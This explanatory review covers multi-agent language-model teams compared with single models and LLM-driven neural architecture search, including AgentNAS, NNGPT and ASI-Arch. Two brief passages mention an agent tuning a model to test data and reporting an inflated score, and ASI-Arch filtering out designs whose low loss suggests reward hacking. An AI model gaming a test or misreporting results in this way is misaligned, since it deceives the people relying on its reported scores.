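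To test the argument, Tran and Kiela gave single models and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required several facts in sequence. They conclude that the single model was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except one too small for any useful reasoning. Budgets are hard to match through a company's interface, however. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a nominal 500 tokens on FRAMES, two of the team designs scored 66 per cent and the single model scored 60. But a single Gemini call tends to stop reasoning well short of its allowance, so a team that makes several calls does more reasoning on the same nominal budget.

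Extra attempts may also account for part of the success of *AOrchestra*, the system whose orchestrator can only delegate or finish. With Gemini 3 Flash, it fixed 82 per cent of the software bugs in its test on the first try, compared with 64 per cent for a simple single-agent loop. Given three tries, the simple loop also fixed 82 per cent at least once, though benefiting from extra tries requires a way to tell which one worked. On command-line tasks, three tries with another single-agent program came within two points of AOrchestra's first try. On general research questions, three tries reached 73 per cent, compared with 80 for AOrchestra.

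Theory and experiment agree fairly well on when communication should help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives three conditions: the agents have different information, an outside check separates good changes from bad ones, or the agents are different models that make different mistakes. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee a benefit. In one test, five copies of the small Llama model each had only some of the facts needed to choose among four candidates. After a debate they chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. In the debates, every agent mentioned all the facts that only it had been given in just 6 per cent of cases.

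### Tasks that can be divided

Most of those experiments used questions that a model can answer without taking any actions. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, tested teams on six benchmarks where agents search, write code or carry out plans. They ran nine models alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions. The table gives average success rates in per cent. The middle column shows teams with an orchestrator, and the last shows whichever of the four designs did best.

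| Task | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 |

In the financial tasks, one worker could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent did this work in sequence and covered less. The crafting tasks had no work to divide among agents. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Over all tasks and designs, the average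 effect of using a team was close to zero.

The division of labour probably explains much of the financial result, but the experiment does not fully separate its effect from that of extra token use. Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of steps, but reported that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. The teams' losses on crafting are more convincing because they occurred despite a larger token budget. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences in those results mean little.

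Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when teams help. Its results suggest that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks, but not always. On office work, a single agent scored 63 per cent, and the best team still gained 3.5 points. The statistical model explains less than half of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87 per cent of the configurations not used to fit it.

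Larger teams use more tokens even when they improve results. Anthropic reports, in an account that Kim and colleagues cite, that its multi-agent research system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams that build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while the total rose with every agent added. These token counts do not measure the quality of the applications.

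The best evidence that a specialised model can beat a general model at the specialised model's own task concerns speed. *One Supervisor, Many Modalities* (Saini and Bishwas, 2026), from the consulting firm PwC, describes an orchestrator that sends images, audio and documents to small models made for each. Its object detector took 180 milliseconds per video frame, while a general model that processed the frame directly took 2.4 seconds. At one frame per second, an hour of video would take 11 minutes with the detector and 2.4 hours with the general model. The researchers report similar accuracy, but their main comparison, on 2,847 requests, was with a system of fixed routing rules, so it does not show how a current general model would do on the same requests.

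### Errors that spread among agents

Teams can fail in some ways that a single agent cannot. MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, lists 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, in three groups: poorly specified tasks or roles, agents that work at cross purposes, and missing or inadequate checks. In the crafting example, the agents did what their roles required, and the mistake was creating those roles.

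Checking by an orchestrator seems to limit the damage from coordination failures, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Kim and colleagues used the records of each run to estimate how much extra work these failures caused. The factor was 17.2 for agents that never communicated and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. But the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high in teams as with a single agent. The estimates of extra work did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other properties of the teams.

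Agents can also keep each other from correcting a mistake. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with divided facts, the facts shared by all five agents pointed to a wrong candidate, and about 79 per cent of first answers named it. Agents that had named this candidate dropped it only 4 per cent of the time when all four teammates had named it too, but 63 per cent of the time when the teammates' messages came from unrelated questions instead.

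Agents that copy one another all make the same mistake, which weakens any method that relies on agents to correct one another. A majority vote, for example, works best when mistakes are independent. In a team that trains models, one agent could tune a model to the test data and report an excellent score. If the orchestrator accepts that score and shares it with the other workers as an example of success, they may also tune their models to the test data.

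### Whether stronger single models will catch up

Researchers disagree about how long coordinated systems will keep an advantage over single models. Those who expect it to last argue that models have different strengths, so a good coordinator can beat each of its workers, and that any better model can become one of those workers. The Conductor is their clearest example, because it beat every worker on every test even when the workers could reason at length. The financial tasks show that the benefit can be large when the work divides naturally.

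The opposing view is that teams mostly make up for weaknesses that newer models will not have. Gao and colleagues, whom both Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela cite, found that the benefits of teams shrink as the underlying models improve. The matched-budget experiments support this view for reasoning questions, and progress since then also fits it. Orchestrator-8B's score of 80.2 per cent on τ²-bench was strong in 2025, and newer models have nearly solved the benchmark's telecom tasks, though Orchestrator-8B's score also covers retail and airline tasks.

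Liu, Luo and colleagues ran E³-Orch with a weak worker model and with a much stronger one, which provides a rough test of the two views. The table compares E³-Orch with Reflexion, the best of their single-agent methods, in which one agent criticises its own attempt and tries again.

| Test | Weak worker: Reflexion | Weak worker: E³-Orch | Gap | Strong worker: Reflexion | Strong worker: E³-Orch | Gap |
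|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 35.0 | 12.7 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.7 | 31.5 | 12.8 | 50.2 | 63.8 | 13.6 |
| MATH500 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 8.7 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 3.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 42.7 | 70.2 | 27.5 | 88.3 | 95.1 | 6.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.8 | 62.7 | 33.9 | 79.1 | 89.4 | 10.3 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 4.5 | 20.5 | 16.0 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
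| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.8 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 17.9 | 26.2 | 8.3 |

The gap shrank sharply on the three tests where the stronger model did well by itself, and barely changed or grew on the other four. Much of the shrinkage on the first three is a ceiling effect. On the household tasks, for example, E³-Orch eliminated 48 per cent of the single agent's failures with the weak worker and 58 per cent with the strong one. These results favour the first camp, but the orchestrator had trained on thousands of tasks, including household and shopping ones, while Reflexion had no training. The comparison also did not require the two methods to use equal resources.

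Both camps may be right about different kinds of team. Having copies of one model debate the same evidence adds little beyond repeated sampling, and better models will probably make it pointless. Workers that supply something the coordinator lacks, such as new documents, a faster detector or a skill found in another company's model, should stay useful for longer. Some machine-learning research is easy to divide among workers, such as twenty training runs with different settings. Finding out why one run failed is harder to divide because, as in the crafting task, each step depends on the last.

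The matched-budget results are also getting old. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest Tran and Kiela tested was Gemini 2.5. Since then, AI companies have built coordination into their products. Anthropic's Claude Code can run teams of agents, and Liu, Luo and colleagues list similar arrangements from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Such products still use a team of workers, but a stronger general model coordinates them instead of a separately trained orchestrator like Orchestrator-8B.

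## Language models and conventional architecture search compared

When a language model proposes a good network, a random search might have found an equally good one in the same number of tries. Programs have searched for network designs since the 1980s, so language models can also be compared with older methods.

### The three parts of a search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides neural architecture search into three parts: the search space, a search method that decides which design to try next, and a way to estimate each design's performance, usually by training it.

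*Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (2026) describes NAS-Bench-201, a widely used search space whose networks are built from a block with four points. Each of the six pairs of points gets one of five operations: no connection, an unchanged copy, an average over neighbouring pixels, or one of two sizes of convolution (a small filter that slides over the image). That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, few enough that researchers have trained them all on three image datasets, so a search can look up each score. Most search spaces are far too large for this, and the search has to train every candidate it tries. Full training gives the most accurate estimate of a candidate's performance, whereas proxy runs can rank designs in the wrong order.

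### From a trained controller to shared weights

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a paper from Google, began the modern period of this research. Zoph and Le used a controller, a small neural network that writes out a design one choice at a time. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller picked a filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), a filter width from the same list, and the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). This gives 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible designs, not counting the choice of which layers to connect directly.

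A program built each design and trained it on 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. It then measured accuracy on 5,000 others, the validation set, and the cube of that accuracy became the reward R. Cubing spreads out the good scores, so accuracies of 90 and 93 per cent give rewards of 0.73 and 0.80. Training moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

(R − b) · ∇θ log P(design)

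where P is the probability that the controller gave to the design and b is a running average of earlier results. Choices in a network that beats the average become more likely, and choices in a worse one become less likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. After final tuning of the training settings, the best one misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, compared with 3.74 per cent for a similar network designed by people. A newer version of that human-designed network had already reached 3.46 per cent. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that the search took two weeks on 800 graphics processors, while *AutoML* (2019) reports four weeks.

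Evolutionary search replaces the controller with a population of designs. It copies a good design, changes something at random, trains the result, and removes an old or weak member of the population. This also took thousands of processor-days when every candidate was trained from scratch. In 2018, ENAS reduced the computation through weight sharing. It trains one large network that contains every design in the search space, and each candidate uses the weights from its part of that network. The search takes about as much computation as training a single network, but the shared weights give a less accurate estimate of how well each design would perform.

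### Why random search is hard to beat

Li and Talwalkar tested how much of this success came from the search methods. They picked designs at random, started training many of them, and stopped the worst early. On CIFAR-10 this method reached an error of 2.85 per cent, against a published 2.89 for ENAS. The two methods were also almost equal on a language task. DARTS, a newer weight-sharing method, did better than random search with early stopping. But when Li and Talwalkar combined random choice with weight sharing, they beat DARTS on the language task and came close to it on images.

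Earlier papers had made random search look weak by giving it only a few tries or by training each of its candidates in full. The new results were also hard to check, because none of 12 papers on new search methods at major conferences since 2018 came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

A short calculation shows why random choice works. If a fraction q of the designs is good enough, the chance that n random picks include at least one of them is

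1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 160 random picks, the chance of finding at least one design in the best 2 per cent is about 96 per cent, however large the search space is. When experts have filled the space with components that already work, the best 2 per cent may score almost the same as the best design. A cleverer method can then improve the score only slightly, sometimes by less than the difference between two training runs of the same network. In a space of mostly bad designs, the best 2 per cent may still be poor.

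### What changes when a language model writes the network

A language model can serve as the search method in a fixed search space. *LM-Searcher* (2025) gives a model the designs tried so far, written as numbers, with their scores, and asks it for the next design. When the researchers scrambled which score belonged to which design, the results got much worse, so the model uses the feedback. But NAS-Bench-201 is a weak test of whether a model searches better than chance. *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* uses 200 tries, and 200 random choices have an 87 per cent chance of including a design in the top 1 per cent.

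A language model can also write the network as a program instead of choosing from a list of options. Zoph and Le's controller could not choose a filter nine pixels high, because nine was not on its list. A language model can write such a filter, or add a kind of layer that no search space includes, though the code may not run.

### How AgentNAS divides the work

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system, AgentNAS, that combines the two approaches. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tests, designs a network and builds a search space around it, and an evolutionary search then explores that space. One of the paper's tasks, Spherical, uses photographs of 100 kinds of object projected onto a rotated hemisphere, which distorts them.

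In the first phase, the model can run code to examine the data. It then proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with its own training settings. Every network gets a proxy run with 30 per cent of the planned training and at most an hour of processor time. The model reads the scores, summarises what worked, and proposes the next batch. The phase ends after 160 networks, or earlier if progress stops. The eight best candidates then train in full, and the one with the best validation score becomes the seed. On Spherical, the first working network had a test error of 77.32 per cent, and the seed had an error of 45.08 per cent.

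In the second phase, the model turns the seed into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Some slots hold a whole stage of the network. Others sit between stages and are empty by default, so the search can insert an extra operation there. One slot changes the learning rate. Twenty slots with eight alternatives each would give 8²⁰ designs, or about 10¹⁸. An early version with a slot for every operation gave about 10⁹⁰, which was far too many.

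The third phase is ordinary evolution. The initial population of 16 consists of the seed, ten copies of it with one or two slots changed, and five random combinations. To make a new candidate, the program draws five members, takes the best, and changes one or two of its slots. The oldest members drop out. This phase also has a limit of 160 networks, and the program again trains the eight best in full. On Spherical, the search replaced the third and fourth stages, added operations near the start and quadrupled the learning rate. The error fell to 38.71 per cent, and the network became about a fifth smaller.

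The Spherical run took 54 hours on eight older graphics processors and cost about $52, of which $17 paid for the language model.

### How much each phase contributes

AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from medical signals to satellite images. The seed alone beat every earlier method on 10 of them, so the evolutionary search added only one more task.

The main results come from one run per task. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each, and the table shows the average error in per cent.

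| Task | Seed | After evolutionary search | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.4 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| CIFARTile (kinds of object in four photographs) | 10.3 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Chesseract (result of a chess game from a position) | 36.6 | 34.6 | 31.2 |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 8.1 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| Language (which language words come from) | 1.64 | 2.10 | 2.08 |

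On Spherical, the evolutionary search lowered the error by 2.2 points on average, compared with 6.4 in the published run, which was one of the best of the ten. The search helped reliably only on the first three tasks. The seeds beat the best earlier result on three of the six tasks and the final designs on two. On Chesseract, the best earlier result came from a random search in another method's search space.

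Jeong and colleagues copied the earlier results from other papers, which trained their networks differently. For example, einspace, a 2024 method that evolves networks from basic operations, trained for 64 passes through the data on tasks where AgentNAS used 150 to 300. AgentNAS's final designs still beat einspace on four of six tasks when trained with einspace's settings, but their error on Spherical rose from 38.71 to 58.83 per cent. Training settings clearly account for a lot of the lead on that task, but not all of it, since tuning only the settings of the language model's first Spherical network for 160 rounds left its error at 68.41 per cent.

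A comparison with equal budgets is more informative. Starting from a standard published network and using 160 tries each, the language model reached 45.08 per cent error on Spherical, while the slots and evolution reached 53.51. Einspace had needed 500 tries to reach 66.37. The language model also did better on four of the other five tasks, although on Darcy Flow the standard network did not fit in memory. But the language model stopped improving sooner, and for several combinations of task and model, switching to evolution at that point gave a better network than spending the same number of further tries on the language model. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the model's proposals each being close to an independent sample, whereas evolution systematically recombines parts.

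Evolution and random search each won on three of six tasks inside the slots, so neither was clearly better. The search space made a much larger difference. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.28 per cent after 160 tries in the slots that the language model had written, but 69.10 per cent after 1,000 tries in einspace's search space. The language model helped mostly by filling the search space with good designs, as human experts did in the older systems.

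Researchers disagree about whether elaborate search methods help when a language model writes the candidates. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared systems that evolve programs with simple methods that ask a model for many programs. With equal budgets, at least one simple method matched or beat an evolutionary system in every setting. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that these simple methods did not consistently beat both of the leading systems, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, in any domain. Both findings can be true, because choosing the better of two simple methods after seeing the results makes simple methods look stronger. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* also proposes a method that is simpler than evolution.

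Building the search space takes a more capable model than designing the seed does. Qwen3.6-35B, a small open-weight model, found better seeds than Sonnet on Spherical and CIFARTile. But some of the alternatives it wrote for the slots were defective, and the error on Language rose from 2.44 per cent for the seed to 52.88 per cent after the search. A user would keep the seed in that case, but Jeong and colleagues exclude it from the final score so that failures of the search stay visible. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly failed to build a search space that passed the checks for one of its Darcy Flow seeds.

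Some of the seeds probably come from the research literature. For Darcy Flow, all three Claude models proposed a Fourier neural operator, a design published in 2021 in the same paper as the data. On seven other tasks the model received no description of the subject, and it correctly identified the subject only for chess. AgentNAS was best on three of those seven tasks, compared with eight of the ten for which the model was given the subject, though the seven also had more earlier methods to beat. Telling the model the subject cut the error on one digit-adding task from 2.42 to 0.88 per cent, but raised the error on chess by four points because the model relied on prior knowledge of chess and explored the data less.

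All 17 tasks suit small networks that fit on one older graphics processor, whereas ASI-Arch and AIRA-Compose search for language model architectures.

### NNGPT and learning from its own designs

*NNGPT* (Kochnev, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Würzburg in which a language model designs networks without a separate architecture search algorithm. The model reads the code of existing networks and writes a complete new one, along with its training settings. A program then trains the network and adds its code and score to a collection used to train the language model. The system has produced more than 5,000 working networks.

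In *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation*, Duvvuri, Vysyaraju and colleagues (2025) found that prompts with three supporting examples gave the best average accuracy, 53.1 per cent against 51.5 with one, though the difference was within the margin of error. On the harder CIFAR-100 photographs, three examples gave a clear gain of 11.6 points over one. With six examples, the model produced almost no usable code.

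Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, repeated the cycle of writing, testing and retraining 22 times. In each cycle, networks joined the language model's training data if they exceeded 40 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one pass through that dataset and their code was not nearly identical to existing code. In total, 455 networks were added. Average accuracy on this test rose from 28 per cent in the first cycle to 51 per cent in the eighteenth, then levelled off. The language model had clearly learned to write networks that train quickly, but simple networks designed by people typically reach 35 to 45 per cent on the same test. Khalid and colleagues do not claim that their designs would outperform others after full training. The novelty check compares only code, so it does not distinguish new ideas from new arrangements of known layers.

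None of these experiments included a random or evolutionary architecture search with the same budget, so they don't show how much the language model adds. Changing the existing networks at random and keeping the best would also raise the average over 22 cycles.

NNGPT does compare the two approaches on training settings. Kochnev and colleagues had language models recommend settings in a single step and compared them with Optuna, a conventional search program. They scored each method by the error of the resulting networks, so lower is better. The best language model scored 0.603 and Optuna 0.636, but the language model's margin of error runs from 0.543 to 0.663, which includes Optuna's score. Optuna's score also seems to be an average over all of its more than 20,000 trials. A search program tries many poor settings before it finds good ones, so its best result would be the fairer comparison,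 although the language model has the advantage of needing only one attempt.

### Tuning one part of a specialised network

*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of language models with random and evolutionary search. Its agents may change only one part of a network, whereas in autoresearch an agent edits the training program. One language model, the analyst, reads a log of past experiments and proposes an idea. A second writes the code, which runs in a closed environment, and a third adds a summary of the result to the log.

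In one task, a spiking network recognises handwritten digits. Its units communicate in pulses, loosely like nerve cells. The agents could change only the decoder, which turns the activity of ten output units into a digit. Picking the most active unit gives 79.88 per cent accuracy. The researchers then gave each method the same catalogue of decoders and 250 tries, and repeated every search ten times. The methods included TPOT, a conventional evolutionary program, and random selection by a small Qwen model prompted to draw evenly from the catalogue.

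| Search | Accuracy of the best decoder, lowest to highest run (%) | Tries before finding it | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.48–89.93 | not reported | $0.07 |
| TPOT | 89.60–90.15 | 201–243 | not reported |
| Agents, Qwen3-30B as analyst | 82.28–89.16 | 15–209 | $5.85 |
| Agents, Perplexity Sonar as analyst | 90.93–92.70 | 8–147 | $16.08 |
| Agents, Claude Opus 4.6 as analyst | 91.22–92.83 | 2–43 | $97.99 |

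The best agent run improved on the original decoder by 13 points, but random choice from the catalogue gains about ten. A strong language model adds another two or three points and finds its best decoder much sooner than evolutionary search does. With the weakest analyst, the agents did worse than random choice and cost about 80 times as much.

The agents also depended on instructions that people had written. The detailed prompt listed 12 classes of decoder and included a running tally of which ones the analyst had tried. With a simpler prompt, Sonar and Qwen found no decoder better than the original in any of their ten runs, but Claude still averaged 91.13 per cent.

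The largest gains came from networks that solve physics equations, where the agents could change how the network's inputs and outputs are represented. On a wave equation with a known solution, the error fell by a factor of about 2,500, but the agents had built the known formula into the network, and Moloshnikov and colleagues warn against reading that figure as a measure of search ability. For a second version of the problem, which has no known exact solution, the score measured how well the network preserved two quantities that should stay constant. In the best run, this error fell by a factor of 325. When two selected designs were each trained ten times, their average errors were 0.0014 and 0.0016, about a hundred times lower than the unmodified network's. An earlier network designed by people had an error of 0.0010. Moloshnikov and colleagues did not run random or evolutionary search on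 the equations, so it is not known how much of the hundredfold gain required a language model.

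## Searches for new language model architectures

AgentNAS searches for small specialised networks. ASI-Arch, from Shanghai, and AIRA, from Meta, use agents to search for new language model architectures. Both test most designs in proxy runs and retrain a few at larger sizes.

### Why people look for alternatives to the Transformer

Nearly all language models are based on the Transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. It alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. In an attention layer, each token takes in information from the tokens before it. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately.

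Attention compares every token with itself and with all earlier ones, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion, or ten thousand times as many. The model also has to keep data about every earlier token in memory while generating text.

Linear attention uses a memory of fixed size instead, a table of numbers that each token updates once. The work then grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In DeltaNet, the version that ASI-Arch started from, each token produces a key k, which acts as a label, and a value v, the information to store under that label. The memory S changes like this:

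S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Sk is what the memory currently returns for the key k, so v − Sk is its error, and β (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the error to correct. If β is 1 and k has length 1, the memory returns exactly v for that key after the update. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, also lets old contents fade. State-space models such as Mamba similarly carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next.

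A memory of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so many developers mix these layers with ordinary attention. In Nemotron Nano 2, NVIDIA (2025) replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. The research institute Ai2 reports that its Olmo Hybrid reached the same score as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens. People have tried only some of the many ways to build and combine such layers.

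### How ASI-Arch works

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, had language models repeatedly rewrite the DeltaNet layer. Each cycle starts with an agent called the Researcher, which receives one of the ten best designs so far to modify, four others from those ranked 11 to 50, and three notes from a library of about 150. The team distilled this library from roughly 100 papers on linear attention, and the system picks notes that match the weaknesses found in the previous experiment. The Researcher writes the new code and the reasons for it together, because an agent that implements someone else's summary often builds something different.

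The system runs two checks on each proposal before training. In the novelty check, it finds the five most similar earlier proposals, and a language model assesses whether the new one is more than a superficial variant. In the sanity check, software and a language model test the code for faults, such as excessive computation or a layer that lets a token use information from later tokens.

The Engineer agent then trains a model with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent uses the error log to try to repair the code. A monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. The system also discards designs whose final training loss is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, since such a model probably has access to the words it is supposed to predict. That would be reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant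 to measure.

Each surviving design gets a fitness score:

Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark accuracy. The function σ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no improvement. J is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance. The rating scale runs from 1 to 10, where DeltaNet is a 5 and Gated DeltaNet is a 10, and the system rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1. A design exactly as good as DeltaNet would score (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44)/3, or about 0.48.

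Because σ flattens out, further measured gains had little effect on fitness after about 900 experiments, and the language model's ratings counted for more. Xu and colleagues intended this, and they note that the ratings kept rising. But the search favours highly rated designs, so rising ratings are weak evidence that the designs were improving.

Finally, an Analyzer agent compares the result with those of closely related designs to estimate what each change contributed. It stores its conclusions in a shared memory for later cycles.

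### From 1,773 experiments to five models

The search used about 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and testing the survivors brought the total to about 20,000.

| Size of model | Training text | Designs tried | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| 340 million weights | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 15 billion tokens | 5 | not applicable |

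A design passed the first stage only if it beat DeltaNet on measured scores and the language model also rated it better. The team then retrained about 150 of the 1,350 designs at 340 million weights and applied a stricter test, which changes later tokens and checks that everything computed for earlier tokens stays the same. All 105 designs that passed beat both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues call them "state of the art", meaning the best results in their own comparison at that size.

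The number of such designs grew in nearly a straight line with the number of experiments, and the paper presents this as evidence that more computing power reliably produces more discoveries. But the threshold for counting a design did not change, and a system that meets a fixed threshold about once in every 17 attempts will produce a straight line even if its designs never improve.

The table compares the five largest models with three that people designed. The first three columns give average accuracy in per cent. The search used the eight development tests, but not the six new tests, to choose designs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

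| Design | 8 development tests | 6 new tests | All 14 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
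| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. On average, the five designs gained 0.77 points on the development tests and 0.29 on the new ones.

### Whether the gains exceed chance

Part of any such difference is luck in which questions a test happens to contain. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the typical size of this luck, called the standard error, is

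√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is about 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, and about 4.5 points on QA4MRE, which has 120. DeltaNet answered 48 of the QA4MRE questions correctly, and FusionGatedFIRNet answered 46.

Sampling error in eleven of the 14 tests gives the overall average a standard error of about 0.4 points, even if the other three (BBQ, MetaBench and SWAG) had no error. The difference between two models with unrelated errors then has a standard error of about 0.57, so a lead must exceed about 1.1 points to meet the usual 95 per cent standard. The best design's lead of 0.97 falls just short. But the models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for another. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.8 and the best design exceeds it. Mamba2's lead of 0.34 is below both thresholds, so describing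 the best design's gain as "three times the gain of Mamba2" means very little.

On the new tests, the five designs' average gain of 0.29 has a standard error of roughly 0.6, even allowing for correlated errors. The gain is too small to confirm that the search did not simply tune its designs to the development tests, although Xu and colleagues take it as confirmation. Perplexity is better evidence because it is calculated from every word of a long text. All five designs have lower perplexity than DeltaNet, and FusionGatedFIRNet's is 7 per cent lower.

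The comparison trained every design on the same amount of text but did not equalise computation. In the team's speed tests, the five designs trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet, processed prompts at roughly half its speed and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory. In the time it took to train one of them on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have been trained on 18 to 22 billion. Nobody knows whether DeltaNet would have matched their results with that extra training. The search allowed slower designs because its monitor stopped only those that were more than twice as slow.

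### How picking the best inflates the winner

Standard errors also leave out differences between training runs. Gated DeltaNet scored almost a point higher than DeltaNet at 340 million weights and about half a point lower at 1.3 billion. Most of the reversal comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where Gated DeltaNet scored 54.0 per cent and DeltaNet 60.6. A model that always answered "yes" would get about 62 per cent, so a small model's score on BoolQ depends heavily on how often it answers yes.

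When luck affects every design's score, the top score in a large group usually includes a lot of good luck. Suppose all the designs in a group are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. On average, the best of 5 will score about 1.2 standard errors above its true quality, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A search that tries more designs will therefore report a higher top score on average, even if none of the designs is better than the others.

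Testing the winning design again corrects for luck in the selection, because the new score played no part in choosing it. ASI-Arch does this twice, at 340 million and at 1.3 billion weights, so its results are much more trustworthy than those from a single round of selection. However, its headline figure is for FusionGatedFIRNet, the best of the five designs in the last round. The five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.56 points on the 14 tests, and FusionGatedFIRNet is 0.41 points above their average. With a standard error of 0.4, luck alone would put the best of five equal designs about 0.46 points above their average, so 0.56 points is probably the better estimate of what a design from this search gains.

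The first round of tests was very noisy. With 500 questions per benchmark, the standard error was about 0.8 points on the average of the seven tests that the paper lists for all 105 designs. The five designs that scored highest at 20 million weights averaged 43.2 per cent when retrained at 340 million, slightly below the 43.4 per cent average for all 105. A top score at 20 million weights therefore did not predict a top score at 340 million, at least among designs good enough to pass.

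The advantage over DeltaNet was also smaller in the larger models. On those seven tests, the 105 designs led by an average of 2.3 points at 340 million weights, and the five finalists led by 0.7 points at 1.3 billion. The larger models were trained on 15 times as much text, so size may not be the only cause.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison with OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code with a language model. With the same language model and about 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced a usable design 37 per cent of the time and OpenEvolve 8 per cent. Xu and colleagues then compare the best scores, 35.0 and 34.1 per cent, but ASI-Arch's is the best of about 45 designs and OpenEvolve's is the best of 10. Because the tests are noisy, having more designs to choose from could account for about half of that gap. ASI-Arch's much lower training loss is harder to explain this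 way. The paper does not test a random search over the same components, the baseline that did so well in conventional architecture search.

### How many of the ideas came from people

Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace every component of every design to the library of human papers, the system's analysis of its own experiments, or an original idea.

| Designs | Human papers | Own experiments | Original |
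|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| The 105 best | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |

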